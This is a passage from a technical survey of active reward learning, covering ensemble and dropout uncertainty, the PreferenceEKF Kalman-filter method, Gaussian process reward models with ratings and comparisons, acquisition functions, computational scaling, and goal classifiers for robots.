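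Clarke concluded that the benefit depends on how many comparisons a good reward model needs and how often the policy produces informative behaviour. If a few dozen comparisons are enough, training is over before the ensemble's uncertainty estimates become useful. A program that scores ten candidates for each query can raise the share of informative queries at most tenfold. If one pair in a thousand is informative, even perfect scoring would yield an informative pair in only about 1% of queries. Scoring every possible pair would avoid this limit, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clips.

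Disagreement can also fail when all the networks make the same mistake. Suppose every labelled clip of a walking robot shows it either fast and upright or slow and slumped. The labels then fit either a reward for speed or a reward for posture. If some networks learn speed and others learn posture, they will disagree about a fast crawl, and the labeller will soon see one. But if posture is much easier to read from the robot's sensors, all the networks may learn posture. They will then give a fast crawl the same low rating, so the variance will be close to zero and the program will not select it for labelling. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help, because they would learn posture too. Random selection would eventually show the labeller a fast crawl if the policy produced one.

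Averaging an ensemble's predictions does not guard against such errors either. The policies that kept up extremely long volleys in Pong were maximising the average of several predictors.

Results from 2021 were more favourable to selecting queries by uncertainty. Lee and colleagues tested uniform selection, disagreement and entropy in PEBBLE. Both uncertainty scores beat uniform selection on a simulated four-legged robot but gave no clear gain on simpler walking and running tasks, which fits Clarke's first property. In B-Pref, disagreement and entropy again beat uniform selection. Programs supplied the labels in both comparisons.

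### Ensembles and dropout on recorded data

Training five networks takes about five times as much computing as training one, so researchers have looked for ways to get several predictions with less computing. The most popular is dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units on each pass. Programmers originally used it only in training, to prevent overfitting. If it stays on afterwards, the same network gives a slightly different prediction each time, and the spread of these predictions can stand in for the disagreement of an ensemble. However, the predictions all come from one set of weights, and their spread depends partly on the fraction of units the programmer chose to switch off, not only on how well the labels determine the prediction.

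Shin and colleagues compared the two methods on recorded data, so the robot never acts during learning. The program picks pairs of clips from a fixed dataset to ask about, learns a reward model from the answers, uses it to rate every recorded step, and trains a policy on the rated data. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, avoids the danger and expense of letting a half-trained robot experiment.

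They first checked whether the usual benchmark tasks could measure the quality of a reward model, by replacing every reward in the data with a constant, either zero or the dataset's average. On many tasks, policies trained with a constant reward did about as well as those trained with the true reward, and sometimes better. On recordings of an expert Hopper, a one-legged robot, the policy scored 572 with the true reward and 617 with a constant one. When all the recorded behaviour is good, a learner that imitates it will do well whatever the rewards are, so a high score on such a task is not evidence of a good reward model. Only five of the tasks were suitable for measuring reward quality, mostly ones with random or varied behaviour in the data.

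The table gives the results on these five, scaled so that a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0.

| Task | Random selection | Ensemble, vote disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, vote disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
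| HalfCheetah (running), random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen tasks | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks. According to the paper's discussion, it did so on all five, but random selection did best on merging traffic. Dropout beat it in only one of ten comparisons. The figures are averages of only three runs, and some overstate the improvement. On the kitchen task, the policy trained on the true reward scored only about 0.3 before rescaling, so a small improvement appears as a large percentage.

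Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on ten of the other 11 tasks, often by less than a point. A trivial reward does nearly as well on most of the 11, so these results add little evidence for ensembles.

Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which six people taught a robot where to go in the medium maze. Each person answered 100 randomly chosen queries, and the program then selected from those. Ensemble disagreement did best, scoring 122.6 before rescaling, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Pooling everyone's answers gave better results than most individuals' answers did, probably because the program had more to choose from.

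### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of $M$ networks multiplies the training time and memory by about $M$, unless the hardware can train the members in parallel. Training time also grows with the number of rounds, because each member is usually retrained on all the labels after every answer. A network that trains only on the newest label tends to forget the older ones.

Suppose a program starts with 8 labels, makes 60 queries one at a time, and after each answer trains each ensemble member for one pass over all the labels so far. Each member then processes 2,310 labels, counting repeats, and five members process 11,550. In practice, training needs many passes. Querying in batches reduces the computation because the networks train only once per batch.

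These computational requirements keep ensembles small. In the scaling tests of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, the larger networks and ensembles did not fit in GPU memory and had to run on CPUs.

### A Kalman filter in place of an ensemble

The same paper proposes PreferenceEKF, which keeps one probability distribution over a network's weights and updates it after each answer. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the filter tracks the reward model and treats each answer from the labeller as a measurement.

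A standard Kalman filter stores a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how errors in different weights are correlated. The matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. The paper's networks have two layers of 64 units. With the 17 sensor readings of HalfCheetah as input, such a network has 5,377 weights, so its full matrix would have about 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF lets the weights vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries.

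To find the directions, the program trains the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps. It discards the first 20 steps and saves the weights at every other step after that, which gives 200 snapshots. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in which a set of points varies, turns these into a matrix $\mathbf A$. The network's weights are then

$$\theta = \mathbf A z + \theta_*,$$

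where $\theta_*$ is the final snapshot and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. Everything the filter learns from now on is about $z$. This works because large networks have far more weights than they need, so a good solution can often be found without changing all of them independently.

The filter describes $z$ by a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Before each update it adds a tiny amount, 0.0001, to the variance in every direction, which keeps it from becoming too certain to learn. It then computes the Bradley–Terry probability $p$ that the labeller prefers clip A to clip B, using the network at the mean, and measures how sensitive $p$ is to each component of $z$:

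$$h = p(1-p)\,\nabla_z\left[R(A)-R(B)\right].$$

If $y$ is 1 when the labeller picks A and 0 when they pick B, the update is

$$s = h^\top\Sigma h + v,\qquad k=\frac{\Sigma h}{s},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+k\,(y-p),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-s\,kk^\top.$$

The paper sets $v$, the assumed variance of the label noise, to 0.07. The Kalman gain, the vector $k$, determines how far the mean moves for a given prediction error $y-p$.

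In an example with one direction, the variance is 0.07, the paper's starting value, and raising $z$ by 1 raises the difference in reward by 4. If $p$ is 0.5, then $h$ is 1 and the gain is 0.5, so a label for A moves the mean up by 0.25 and halves the variance. If $p$ is 0.95, the same label moves the mean up by only 0.009 and leaves the variance almost unchanged. One answer to an uncertain query therefore changes the filter's estimate much more than one answer to an easy query.

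The formula treats the Bradley–Terry curve as a straight line near the current mean. This is least accurate when the model is confidently wrong. If $p$ is 0.99 and the labeller picks B, the mean moves by only 0.04, less than a sixth as far as in the uncertain case, although the answer was much more surprising. This protects the model from a mistaken label but makes the model's own errors slow to correct. To reduce the inaccuracy, the program recomputes the line around the new estimate and repeats the update, five times per answer in total.

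To choose the next query, the program draws 100 values of $z$ from the Gaussian, turns each into a full network, and computes the information gain of every pair in the pool. Drawing more networks requires no more training, and the filter doesn't have to reprocess old labels because $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ already summarise them.

### Speed and accuracy of the filter

The researchers ran the 60-query tests from the previous section with 12 random seeds on each of the 12 tasks. Besides an ensemble of five and dropout, they tested two other methods. The first, a Laplace approximation, trains one network and then fits a Gaussian around its final weights. The second samples many versions of the network's last layer by a random walk (Markov chain Monte Carlo) and keeps the other layers fixed.

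PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as the ensemble. With information gain, it took an average of 12.1 minutes, compared with 355 minutes for the Laplace approximation and 780 minutes for last-layer sampling. With random queries it took 9.9 minutes, so choosing queries by information gain added about two seconds per query.

Much of the filter's advantage comes from not retraining on old labels. When the researchers limited the other methods' training to the same amount of computation as the filter's, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn the preferences. Last-layer sampling still learned them, but more slowly than the filter.

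PreferenceEKF's reward models were also significantly more accurate than those of the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation. Its lead over last-layer sampling could be due to chance ($p=0.064$), so its main advantage over that method is speed. In the main experiment, the ensemble had five members while the other methods drew 100 samples. The researchers repeated the test with five members or samples for every method, and PreferenceEKF still performed best.

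In a separate test with three runs, PreferenceEKF with five samples typically gave the labeller's actual answer a probability of about 80%. An ensemble of five networks gave it 60%, and even an ensemble of 100 gave it only 73%. Dropout stayed between 44% and 54% regardless of the number of samples, which is about what guessing would achieve. Together with the results of Shin and colleagues, this is strong evidence against dropout as a low-compute substitute in this kind of task.

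The filter is not very sensitive to how the program finds its directions. With enough of them, random directions worked about as well as those from the snapshots, and the filter needed no labels to start. It is far more sensitive to its three noise settings. If the starting variance is too large and the assumed label noise too small, the model overfits after a few queries and then gets steadily worse. With the opposite settings, it hardly learns at all. The researchers tried several values of each setting, but a user with a budget of 60 labels would have few to spare for this tuning.

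Information gain was the only score that matched or beat random selection for all five methods. For the filter itself, it only matched random selection, so most of PreferenceEKF's benefit would remain if the queries were random.

### Human labels, real robots and final policies

In these experiments, a program answered the queries according to a single reward function. The researchers also trained all five methods on comparisons that crowd workers had made for an earlier project. None of these reward models predicted the answers well, and active selection did not beat random selection for any method.

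The paper's explanation is that different workers wanted different things. PreferenceEKF uses a single Gaussian, which has one peak, so it cannot represent two conflicting opinions. This limitation can't be the whole explanation, because the ensemble doesn't have it and also failed. Every method fitted each reward model to the mixed answers as if they came from one person. Under that assumption, a real difference of opinion looks like label noise, and more queries will not remove it. The workers may also have made more mistakes than the simulated labeller, and the experiment does not separate disagreement from mistakes.

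Tests on real robot recordings went better. For three tasks, such as putting a block in a bowl, the program paired a successful attempt with a failed one and labelled the success as preferred. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling learned these preferences best. However, these automatic labels contained none of the conflicts that may have spoiled the crowd data.

The update becomes very slow when the input has hundreds of thousands of numbers, as camera images do. The researchers therefore first ran the images through a network that reduced each clip to 512 numbers, and applied the filter only to the layers after it. They also needed 150 labelled comparisons to start, instead of eight. With images, PreferenceEKF did about as well as an ensemble, and selecting queries helped on some of the three tasks but not others. It is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size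 of a language model.

The last test was whether the more accurate reward models lead to better behaviour. For each method, the researchers trained policies on the recorded data with the learned rewards, repeating this five times per task. Although the reward models clearly differed in accuracy, the policies from all the methods performed about equally well, and on par with or slightly below policies trained on the true reward.

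The paper notes that other researchers have also found only a loose connection between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy. The tasks may partly explain this, because they come from D4RL, where Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward was often good enough. However, the new experiments included a zero-reward policy as a check, and it did worst on most tasks. Training a good policy also requires only enough information to tell good actions from bad ones, and even the weaker reward models seem to have provided that on these tasks. If so, labels that make the reward model more accurate beyond that point don't help someone who only wants a good policy.

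## Gaussian process reward models

A Gaussian process calculates uncertainty with a formula, whereas an ensemble estimates it from the differences between a few trained networks. The Gaussian process treats the unknown reward function as a random draw from a probability distribution over functions, and each label narrows that distribution. For any behaviour, it gives a mean, which serves as the predicted reward, and a variance, which measures model uncertainty.

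The formula depends on how similar two behaviours are. The programmer describes each behaviour by a short list of features $o$, such as the forces on a robot's fingertips, and chooses a kernel. This is a function that gives the covariance between the rewards of any two behaviours before the first label arrives. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

$$k(o,o')=\theta_0^2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert o-o'\rVert^2}{2\theta_1^2}\right).$$

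Here $\theta_0^2$ is the variance of the reward before any labels. The length scale $\theta_1$ sets how quickly the correlation between the rewards of two behaviours falls with the distance between them. The correlation is 0.61 at one length scale and 0.01 at three.

### Predictions from numerical ratings

Suppose a labeller has rated $n$ behaviours, and each rating equals the true reward plus random noise with variance $\beta$. Let $R$ be the list of ratings and $\mathbf k$ the list of kernel values between a new behaviour $o$ and the rated ones. The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between the rated behaviours, with $\beta$ added along its diagonal. If the expected reward was zero before any ratings, the new behaviour's reward has mean and variance

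$$\mu(o)=\mathbf k^\top K^{-1}R,\qquad \sigma^2(o)=k(o,o)-\mathbf k^\top K^{-1}\mathbf k.$$

In a simple example, the model has one feature, a kernel with unit variance and unit length scale, and a noise variance of 0.1. The labeller has given one rating, a 1 for a behaviour at position 0. $K$ is then the single number 1.1, so at position 0 the mean is $1/1.1$, or 0.91, and the variance is $1-1/1.1$, or 0.09. The mean is a little below the rating because the model allows for noise. At position 2, the kernel value is $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, which gives a mean of 0.12 and a variance of 0.98, barely below the variance of 1 before the rating.

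The ratings do not appear in the formula for the variance, so before asking for a new rating, the program can calculate how much it would reduce the uncertainty. A second rating at position 0 would lower the variance there from 0.09 to 0.05, while one at position 2 would lower it there from 0.98 to 0.09. The drawback is that a surprising rating does not make the model less certain unless the program also re-estimates the length scale and the noise.

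### Deciding whether to ask at all

In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used these formulas to teach robots from occasional ratings. They preferred ratings to comparisons because a comparison carries at most one bit, whereas psychologists had found that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging a stimulus that varies in one dimension. In the model, $\beta$ represents the inconsistency of human ratings, and the program estimates both $\beta$ and the kernel's settings from the ratings.

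The robot tries a batch of movements, the Gaussian process predicts a reward for each, and the program shifts the policy towards the better ones. It limits the size of each shift so that earlier ratings stay relevant. After each batch, it decides whether to ask for ratings:

1. An acquisition function scores every outcome the robot has produced so far, including those with ratings. The program does not consider other outcomes, because it cannot tell which movements would produce them or whether they are physically possible.
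2. If the outcome with the highest score already has a rating, the program asks nothing more until the next batch.
3. Otherwise it divides the standard deviation of its prediction by that of the noise, $\sigma(o)/\sqrt\beta$. If the ratio is no higher than a threshold $\lambda$, it also stops.
4. If the ratio is higher, the robot repeats the movement, the labeller rates it, and the program updates the model and returns to step 1.

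In the example, the ratio is 0.95 at position 0 and 3.1 at position 2, so with $\lambda=1.5$ the program would ask only about position 2. The ratio at a rated outcome is always below 1, so with any threshold of 1 or more the program never asks about the same outcome twice. Higher thresholds work like a minimum spacing between ratings. In the example, an outcome must be at least 0.3 length scales from the rated one to pass $\lambda=1.3$, 0.4 to pass $\lambda=1.5$ and 1.5 to pass $\lambda=3$. With $\lambda=5$ the program would never ask anything, because the ratio cannot exceed $\theta_0/\sqrt\beta$, which is 3.16 here. A threshold that works well for one task may therefore prevent all queries in another task with a noisier labeller.

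### Three ways to nominate an outcome

The acquisition functions come from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Let $f^*$ be the reward of the best rated outcome, $\xi$ a small margin that the programmer chooses, and $M=(\mu(o)-f^*-\xi)/\sigma(o)$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ for its density, the scores are

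$$\text{PI}=\Phi(M),\qquad \text{EI}=(\mu(o)-f^*-\xi)\,\Phi(M)+\sigma(o)\,\varphi(M),\qquad \text{UCB}=\mu(o)+c\,\sigma(o).$$

Probability of improvement (PI) is the chance that an outcome beats the best one so far. Expected improvement (EI) also accounts for the size of the improvement. The upper confidence bound (UCB) is an optimistic estimate of the reward, and a larger $c$ raises it most for unfamiliar outcomes.

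Suppose the robot in the example has produced outcomes at positions 0, 0.5 and 2, and only the one at 0 has a rating. With $f^*=0.91$, no margin and $c=2$, the scores are as follows.

| Position | Mean | Standard deviation | PI | EI | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rated) | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 2.11 |

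Each score is highest at a different outcome. Probability of improvement is highest at the outcome that already has a rating, so the program doesn't ask for a new one. Expected improvement is highest at the nearby outcome at 0.5, and the confidence bound is highest at the unfamiliar outcome at 2.

Daniel and colleagues found the same pattern on a simulated five-joint arm that had to reach a target. A program supplied the ratings, with added noise. The choice of score had little effect on final performance but a large effect on the number of queries. The confidence bound used many ratings, partly because the recommended value of $c$ grows as ratings accumulate. Probability of improvement used the fewest and gave the lowest final performance.

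The threshold had a large effect on the same task. Performance was stable up to $\lambda=1.3$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.3 to 1.5 cut the number of queries by about half but moderately reduced performance, and much higher values prevented the robot from learning the task. Stopping when the best outcome already had a rating also avoided many queries without reducing final performance. The robot learned similarly when a person replaced the program.

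Describing behaviour by its outcome was essential. The arm's movement depended on 100 control settings, but the Gaussian process took as input only five numbers derived from the arm's joint angles. A standard Bayesian optimiser that predicted the reward directly from the 100 settings had not found a good solution after 50 ratings.

In a separate task, where a movement had to pass through two given points, the researchers compared ratings with demonstrations. Five demonstrations led to a better policy than five ratings (scores of 994 and 971), but 20 ratings did slightly better than 20 demonstrations (999 and 996). None of these experiments selected outcomes at random for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the reduction in ratings came from choosing the outcomes well and how much from asking rarely.

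### A robot hand that asked when it broke

In the main test, a real five-fingered hand with 15 joints had to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal. The hand had no camera, and the Gaussian process's only input was the size of the force at each fingertip. An expert rated grasps from −1,000 to 1,000. The team used probability of improvement with $\lambda=3$, which is much stricter than the values that worked best in simulation.

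In each of three trials, the robot made 150 grasps and learned to hold the box securely and the right way up. The first trial needed six ratings and the second twelve. In the third, a thumb joint failed after about 80 grasps, and the robot could no longer produce the grasps that had earned high ratings. As it tried other grasps, it reached combinations of forces far from any it had ratings for, so the variance rose and triggered more requests for ratings. The robot learned a new way to grasp the box, and the trial used 27 ratings in total. A fixed schedule of queries would probably have responded more slowly, since queries would not have become more frequent after the joint failed.

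The researchers also wrote a simple reward by hand, based on the total force of the fingers. With it, the robot learned to lift the box but not to keep it upright. The learned reward carried over to a wooden pestle, which the robot learned to grasp using only the ratings from the first trial, although its fingers had to take different positions. The researchers ran only one such trial, and the pestle was similar in size to the box.

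Six ratings are very few for estimating a length scale, a noise level and a reward function. An error in the noise estimate shifts every ratio that the program compares with $\lambda$. The grasping results show that the method can work despite this, but it's hard to say how reliably from three trials on one object.

### Why comparisons need an approximation

Many labellers find it easier to compare two behaviours than to rate one. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, adapted the Gaussian process to comparisons. They assume that the labeller prefers A to B with probability

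$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the labeller's noise. This is the probit model. Its curve has nearly the same shape as that of the Bradley–Terry model but is easier to combine with a Gaussian distribution. Since comparisons depend only on differences in reward, the program sets the reward of an arbitrary reference behaviour to zero.

With ratings, the distribution of the reward stays Gaussian after every label, so the formulas for its mean and variance are exact. With comparisons, it does not stay Gaussian. Suppose the difference in reward between A and B has mean 0 and variance 1, and $s$ is 1. A rating of the difference with the same amount of noise would leave a Gaussian with variance 0.5. The answer "A" means only that the difference plus some noise is positive. It makes negative values less likely without ruling them out,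 which leaves a lopsided distribution with mean 0.56 and variance 0.68.

Wu and Gardner (2026) show in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* that adding one comparison to a Gaussian process gives an extended skew normal distribution, whose mean has an exact formula. However, each further comparison cuts the distribution along another direction, and the exact result soon becomes too hard to compute.

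Programs therefore replace the lopsided distribution with a Gaussian. Bıyık's team used the Laplace approximation, which takes the most probable reward values as the mean and sets the variance from how sharply the probability falls around them. In the example, it gives a mean of 0.51 and a variance of 0.66, close to the exact values. It is much less accurate when the labeller is nearly perfect. With a noise variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the exact mean is 0.79 but the approximate mean is 0.24, because the most probable value lies close to the cut and far from the average. Another method, expectation propagation, is more accurate but slower.

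### Choosing a comparison without sampling

Once the posterior is Gaussian, the information gain of a comparison has a closed form, so the program does not need to sample reward models. Let $\Delta$ be the predicted difference in reward and $g$ its variance, which is

$$g=\text{Var}[R(A)]+\text{Var}[R(B)]-2\,\text{Cov}[R(A),R(B)].$$

If we replace the entropy of the labeller's answer with a bell curve of almost the same shape, the information gain in bits is approximately

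$$I\approx h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s^2+g}}\right)\right)-\sqrt{\frac{c}{c+g}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2(c+g)}\right),\qquad c=\frac{\pi\ln 2}{2}\,s^2,$$

where $h$ is the entropy function used earlier. With $s=1$, a pair with equal predicted rewards is worth 0.28 bits if $g$ is 1 but only 0.04 bits if $g$ is 0.1. If $g$ is 1 and the predicted difference is 2, the value is 0.12 bits, because the model can already guess the answer.

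The covariance term keeps the program from comparing near-duplicates. If A and B are almost the same, their rewards rise and fall together, so $g$ is close to zero even when both rewards are very uncertain. If a behaviour is compared with itself, $g$ is exactly zero. Volume removal can choose such a pair because both answers would be equally likely.

### Nonlinear rewards in simulation

The usual alternative with so few labels is a linear reward, a weighted sum of the features. It needs fewer labels but cannot represent a preference for a moderate value of a feature. For example, a model with a single weight for speed cannot represent a driver who prefers 100 km/h to both 60 and 140.

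Bıyık's team compared linear and Gaussian process reward models on the driving task, with four features, and on Tosser, with two. Simulated labellers answered up to 200 queries using either a linear or a quadratic reward. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process learned better, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely from run to run. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

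The extended version of the paper, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (2023), added the Swimmer robot, described by ten raw averages of its joint angles, speeds and torques. When the true reward for Swimmer was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 queries, but it was improving.

Information gain beat random selection on all three tasks, with the same Gaussian process in both cases. The result depends on how the researchers tested accuracy. They generated the pool from random actions, so most trajectories showed a car barely moving or a robot missing the object. The test trajectories came from the same source, but the researchers kept only a varied subset. They point out that without this step, random selection could have looked as good as active selection or better, because the test would have consisted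 mostly of the uneventful trajectories that random queries cover well. Using a varied test set is reasonable for a robot that is meant to perform a task, but it favours the active method.

### Fifteen questions about mini-golf

Unlike most studies in this field, the 2020 paper also used human labellers to compare active and random queries. Ten people taught a Fetch robot to play a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately scored the targets from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about where the targets were and learned the reward as a function of the speed and angle of its shot. Each person answered 15 queries for each of three methods, in shuffled order, plus five random queries for testing.

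| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random selection | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

Both advantages of the active Gaussian process were statistically significant, but the ratings are more convincing than the accuracy. With only 50 test answers in all, the difference in accuracy is 37 correct predictions against 31. The same people rated the shots from all three methods without knowing the order.

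The linear model was poorly suited to this task because a weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme. It could only recommend shots at the edge of the robot's range, so it did well only when someone's favourite target happened to be there. Distances to the targets would have been better features, but computing them requires knowing where the targets are. The comparison between active and random queries is fairer, because both used the same model and two features.

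### Learning the whole reward or finding its peak

Finding the best trajectory does not require knowing which of two bad ones is worse. The 2023 paper therefore tested a variant that always includes the trajectory with the highest predicted reward in the comparison and uses information gain to choose only the other. On the driving task and Swimmer, this variant found good trajectories sooner than unrestricted information gain. Unrestricted selection overtook it on the driving task after many queries, probably because the variant neglected regions where the predicted reward was wrongly low. On Tosser, which has two features, the two methods did about equally well. Random selection was clearly worse on all three tasks.

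The restriction also addresses a user-centred complaint about information gain. According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), a robot that maximises information gain offers behaviours it predicts to be equally good, because the user's answer would break the tie. Users may then see little improvement even though the robot's model of their preferences is getting more accurate.

Wu and Gardner take a more direct approach with the knowledge gradient, which measures how much the highest predicted reward is expected to rise after the labeller answers. Their formula for the mean after one comparison makes this score exact for a given Gaussian process. If $s=1$ and the labeller prefers A to B, the predicted reward of any behaviour $x$ changes from $\mu(x)$ to

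$$\mu(x)+\frac{\varphi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}[R(x),R(A)-R(B)]}{\sqrt{g+1}},\qquad \tau=\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{g+1}}.$$

If the answer is that A is better than B, the predicted reward rises for behaviours whose reward tends to be high when A beats B and falls for those that resemble B. For each candidate pair, the program finds the highest predicted reward after each possible answer and averages the two, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then picks the pair with the highest average.

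On six test functions with two to seven inputs, each method started with four comparisons per input and then chose 100 more. When a simulated labeller got about 10% of the hardest comparisons wrong, the knowledge gradient beat evenly spread random queries and two other acquisition functions on five of the six functions. It remained competitive when the error rate rose to 30%. Because the tests used mathematical functions rather than robot tasks, the results apply to finding a function's maximum, not to training a policy.

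### How the cost grows with the number of labels

A Gaussian process keeps all its labelled behaviours and uses them for every prediction. With $n$ ratings, the matrix $K$ has $n^2$ entries, and the time to invert it grows with $n^3$. Doubling the number of ratings therefore quadruples the memory and multiplies the inversion time by eight. Each comparison involves two behaviours, so $N$ comparisons can need a matrix with $2N$ rows.

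With 50 comparisons, the matrix has 10,000 entries and inverting it takes roughly a million operations, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. With the 5,500 labels that Christiano and colleagues used in their Atari tests, the matrix would have 121 million entries and take up about a gigabyte. Inverting it once would take over a trillion operations, and the Laplace approximation needs several matrix calculations of this size after every answer.

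Sparse approximations avoid most of this computation by summarising the function at a small number of points, called inducing points. With $m$ of them, the time grows with $nm^2$ instead of $n^3$. Wu and Gardner use at most 200. They start with the labelled points and 100 points spread evenly over the domain. If the total exceeds 200, they keep the points that reduce the variance most. With 200 inducing points, the Atari example would need about 3,000 times fewer operations, but the model can miss detail between the points.

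*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) uses random Fourier features. The program passes each behaviour through a fixed set of random waves, chosen so that the similarity between two lists of wave values approximates the kernel. The reward is a weighted sum of the waves, so the program only has to track a distribution over the weights, and the number of weights stays the same however many labels arrive.

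Choosing the query can take far longer than updating the model. In the 2023 paper, finding the most informative pair among 1,000 trajectories took 83 seconds on average, so a labeller would wait more than four and a half hours over a session of 200 queries. Fixing one side of the comparison reduced the time to 0.12 seconds, because only 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs include a given trajectory. Scoring a pair took between 0.1 and 0.2 milliseconds in both cases.

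Much of the wait seems avoidable. The score depends only on the means and covariances of the 1,000 trajectories, and the covariances fit into a matrix with a million entries. A program could calculate this matrix once per query and look up the values for every pair.

### How the cost grows with the number of features

Adding features causes a problem that faster computers do not solve. The kernel can only generalise a label to nearby behaviours, and behaviours get further apart as the number of features grows. Suppose every feature varies independently with a standard deviation of one length scale. With two features, two behaviours at a typical distance have a kernel value of about 0.14, so a label for one still gives a little information about the other. With ten features, the value is about 0.00005, so the variance for nearly every new behaviour is close to its maximum and the acquisition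 function has little basis for choosing between them.

A longer length scale would make the behaviours look similar again, but it would also smooth out the bends in the reward function that the Gaussian process was meant to capture. Giving each feature its own length scale, as Wu and Gardner do, lets the model ignore features that don't matter, but the program still has to use the same few labels to learn which features those are.

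Park and Collins measured this effect in simulations of assistive devices such as exoskeletons. A person tries a setting of the device, sensors record outcomes such as energy use, and the person says whether it was better than the previous setting. Because nobody knows in advance what outcomes a setting will produce for a particular person, the program learns a second model to predict them. With eight outcomes, the average numbers of comparisons needed to bring the error in predicted preferences down to 10% were:

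| Selection method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 958 |
| Information gain | 563 |
| Lookahead | 413 |

The lookahead method estimates how much an answer would reduce the remaining information gain across a set of other settings, especially those where the person's preference is still in doubt. A trial also scores higher if it would improve the prediction of outcomes. At two minutes per comparison, the method would save 18 hours compared with random selection but still take almost 14.

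These totals are high partly because the test included many pairs of nearly equal reward. On pairs that differed more clearly, the lookahead method needed only about 50 comparisons. A user who only wants to avoid bad settings could therefore stop much sooner than one who needs to rank nearly equal ones.

Information gain lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more comparisons than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that it favored queries in parts of the space with almost no labels, where plausible reward functions can differ greatly. Answers to these queries score well on information gain but are of little use in the rest of the space. The lookahead method kept its advantage at every number of outcomes tested.

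The 30 simulated people in the main experiment had reward functions drawn from the same kind of Gaussian process that the learner assumed, which could have made the task too easy. After 1,000 queries, the error was 6.9% for these people and between 6.4% and 7.7% for simulated people whose rewards came from three other kinds of function, so matching the learner's assumption made little difference. The method has not yet been tested with real people.

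### Where the features come from

Someone has to choose the features, and a bad choice limits the model no matter how many labels it gets. In the exoskeleton simulations, leaving out an outcome that people cared about sharply increased the error, while adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm. Park and Collins recommend keeping any feature that plausibly matters, but only up to a point, because each extra feature spreads the same labels over a larger space.

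Learning the features from data would remove the need to choose them by hand. Bıyık's team considers it unrealistic to feed whole trajectories into the kernel and leaves learning the features and reward together to future work. Park and Collins mention an earlier method that adds features from a neural network to a linear reward model, but they too fix the features in advance.

A network trained on unlabelled data could supply features without using any of the label budget, but it would still have to compress a clip into very few numbers. The image network in the previous section produced 512, far more than the ten that already slowed progress on Swimmer, so an ensemble is more practical for camera images.

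With only tens of labels, the cubic computation time does not matter, and whether a Gaussian process works depends on the number and quality of the features. Two well-chosen features were enough for mini-golf with 15 comparisons, and five fingertip forces were enough for grasping with 6 to 27 ratings. With eight or ten features, a linear model is the safer choice if the reward is roughly linear. If it is not, the Gaussian process eventually does better as labels are added. In the exoskeleton simulations, the linear model's error levelled off above 10%, while the Gaussian process's error kept falling.

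## Goal classifiers queried with yes-or-no labels

A goal classifier learns directly from camera images, so no one has to choose features. To teach a robot to shelve books, for example, a user puts a book on the shelf by hand, takes photographs, and trains a neural network to distinguish these from pictures of the unfinished task. For any new image $s$, the network estimates the probability $p(s)$ that the image shows success.

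### From a probability to a reward

The usual reward is the natural logarithm of the classifier's success probability, $\log p(s)$. It is always negative and approaches zero as success becomes more certain. Raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so the robot gets credit for early progress. If the reward were $p$ itself, the first improvement would add only 0.009.

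This works only if the probability rises gradually, and neural networks' outputs tend to jump from near 0 to near 1. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) smooths the jump with mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images. A blend of 70% success photograph and 30% failure photograph gets the label 0.7. In simulation, mixup helped greatly with opening a door and picking up a ball but made pushing a mug slightly worse.

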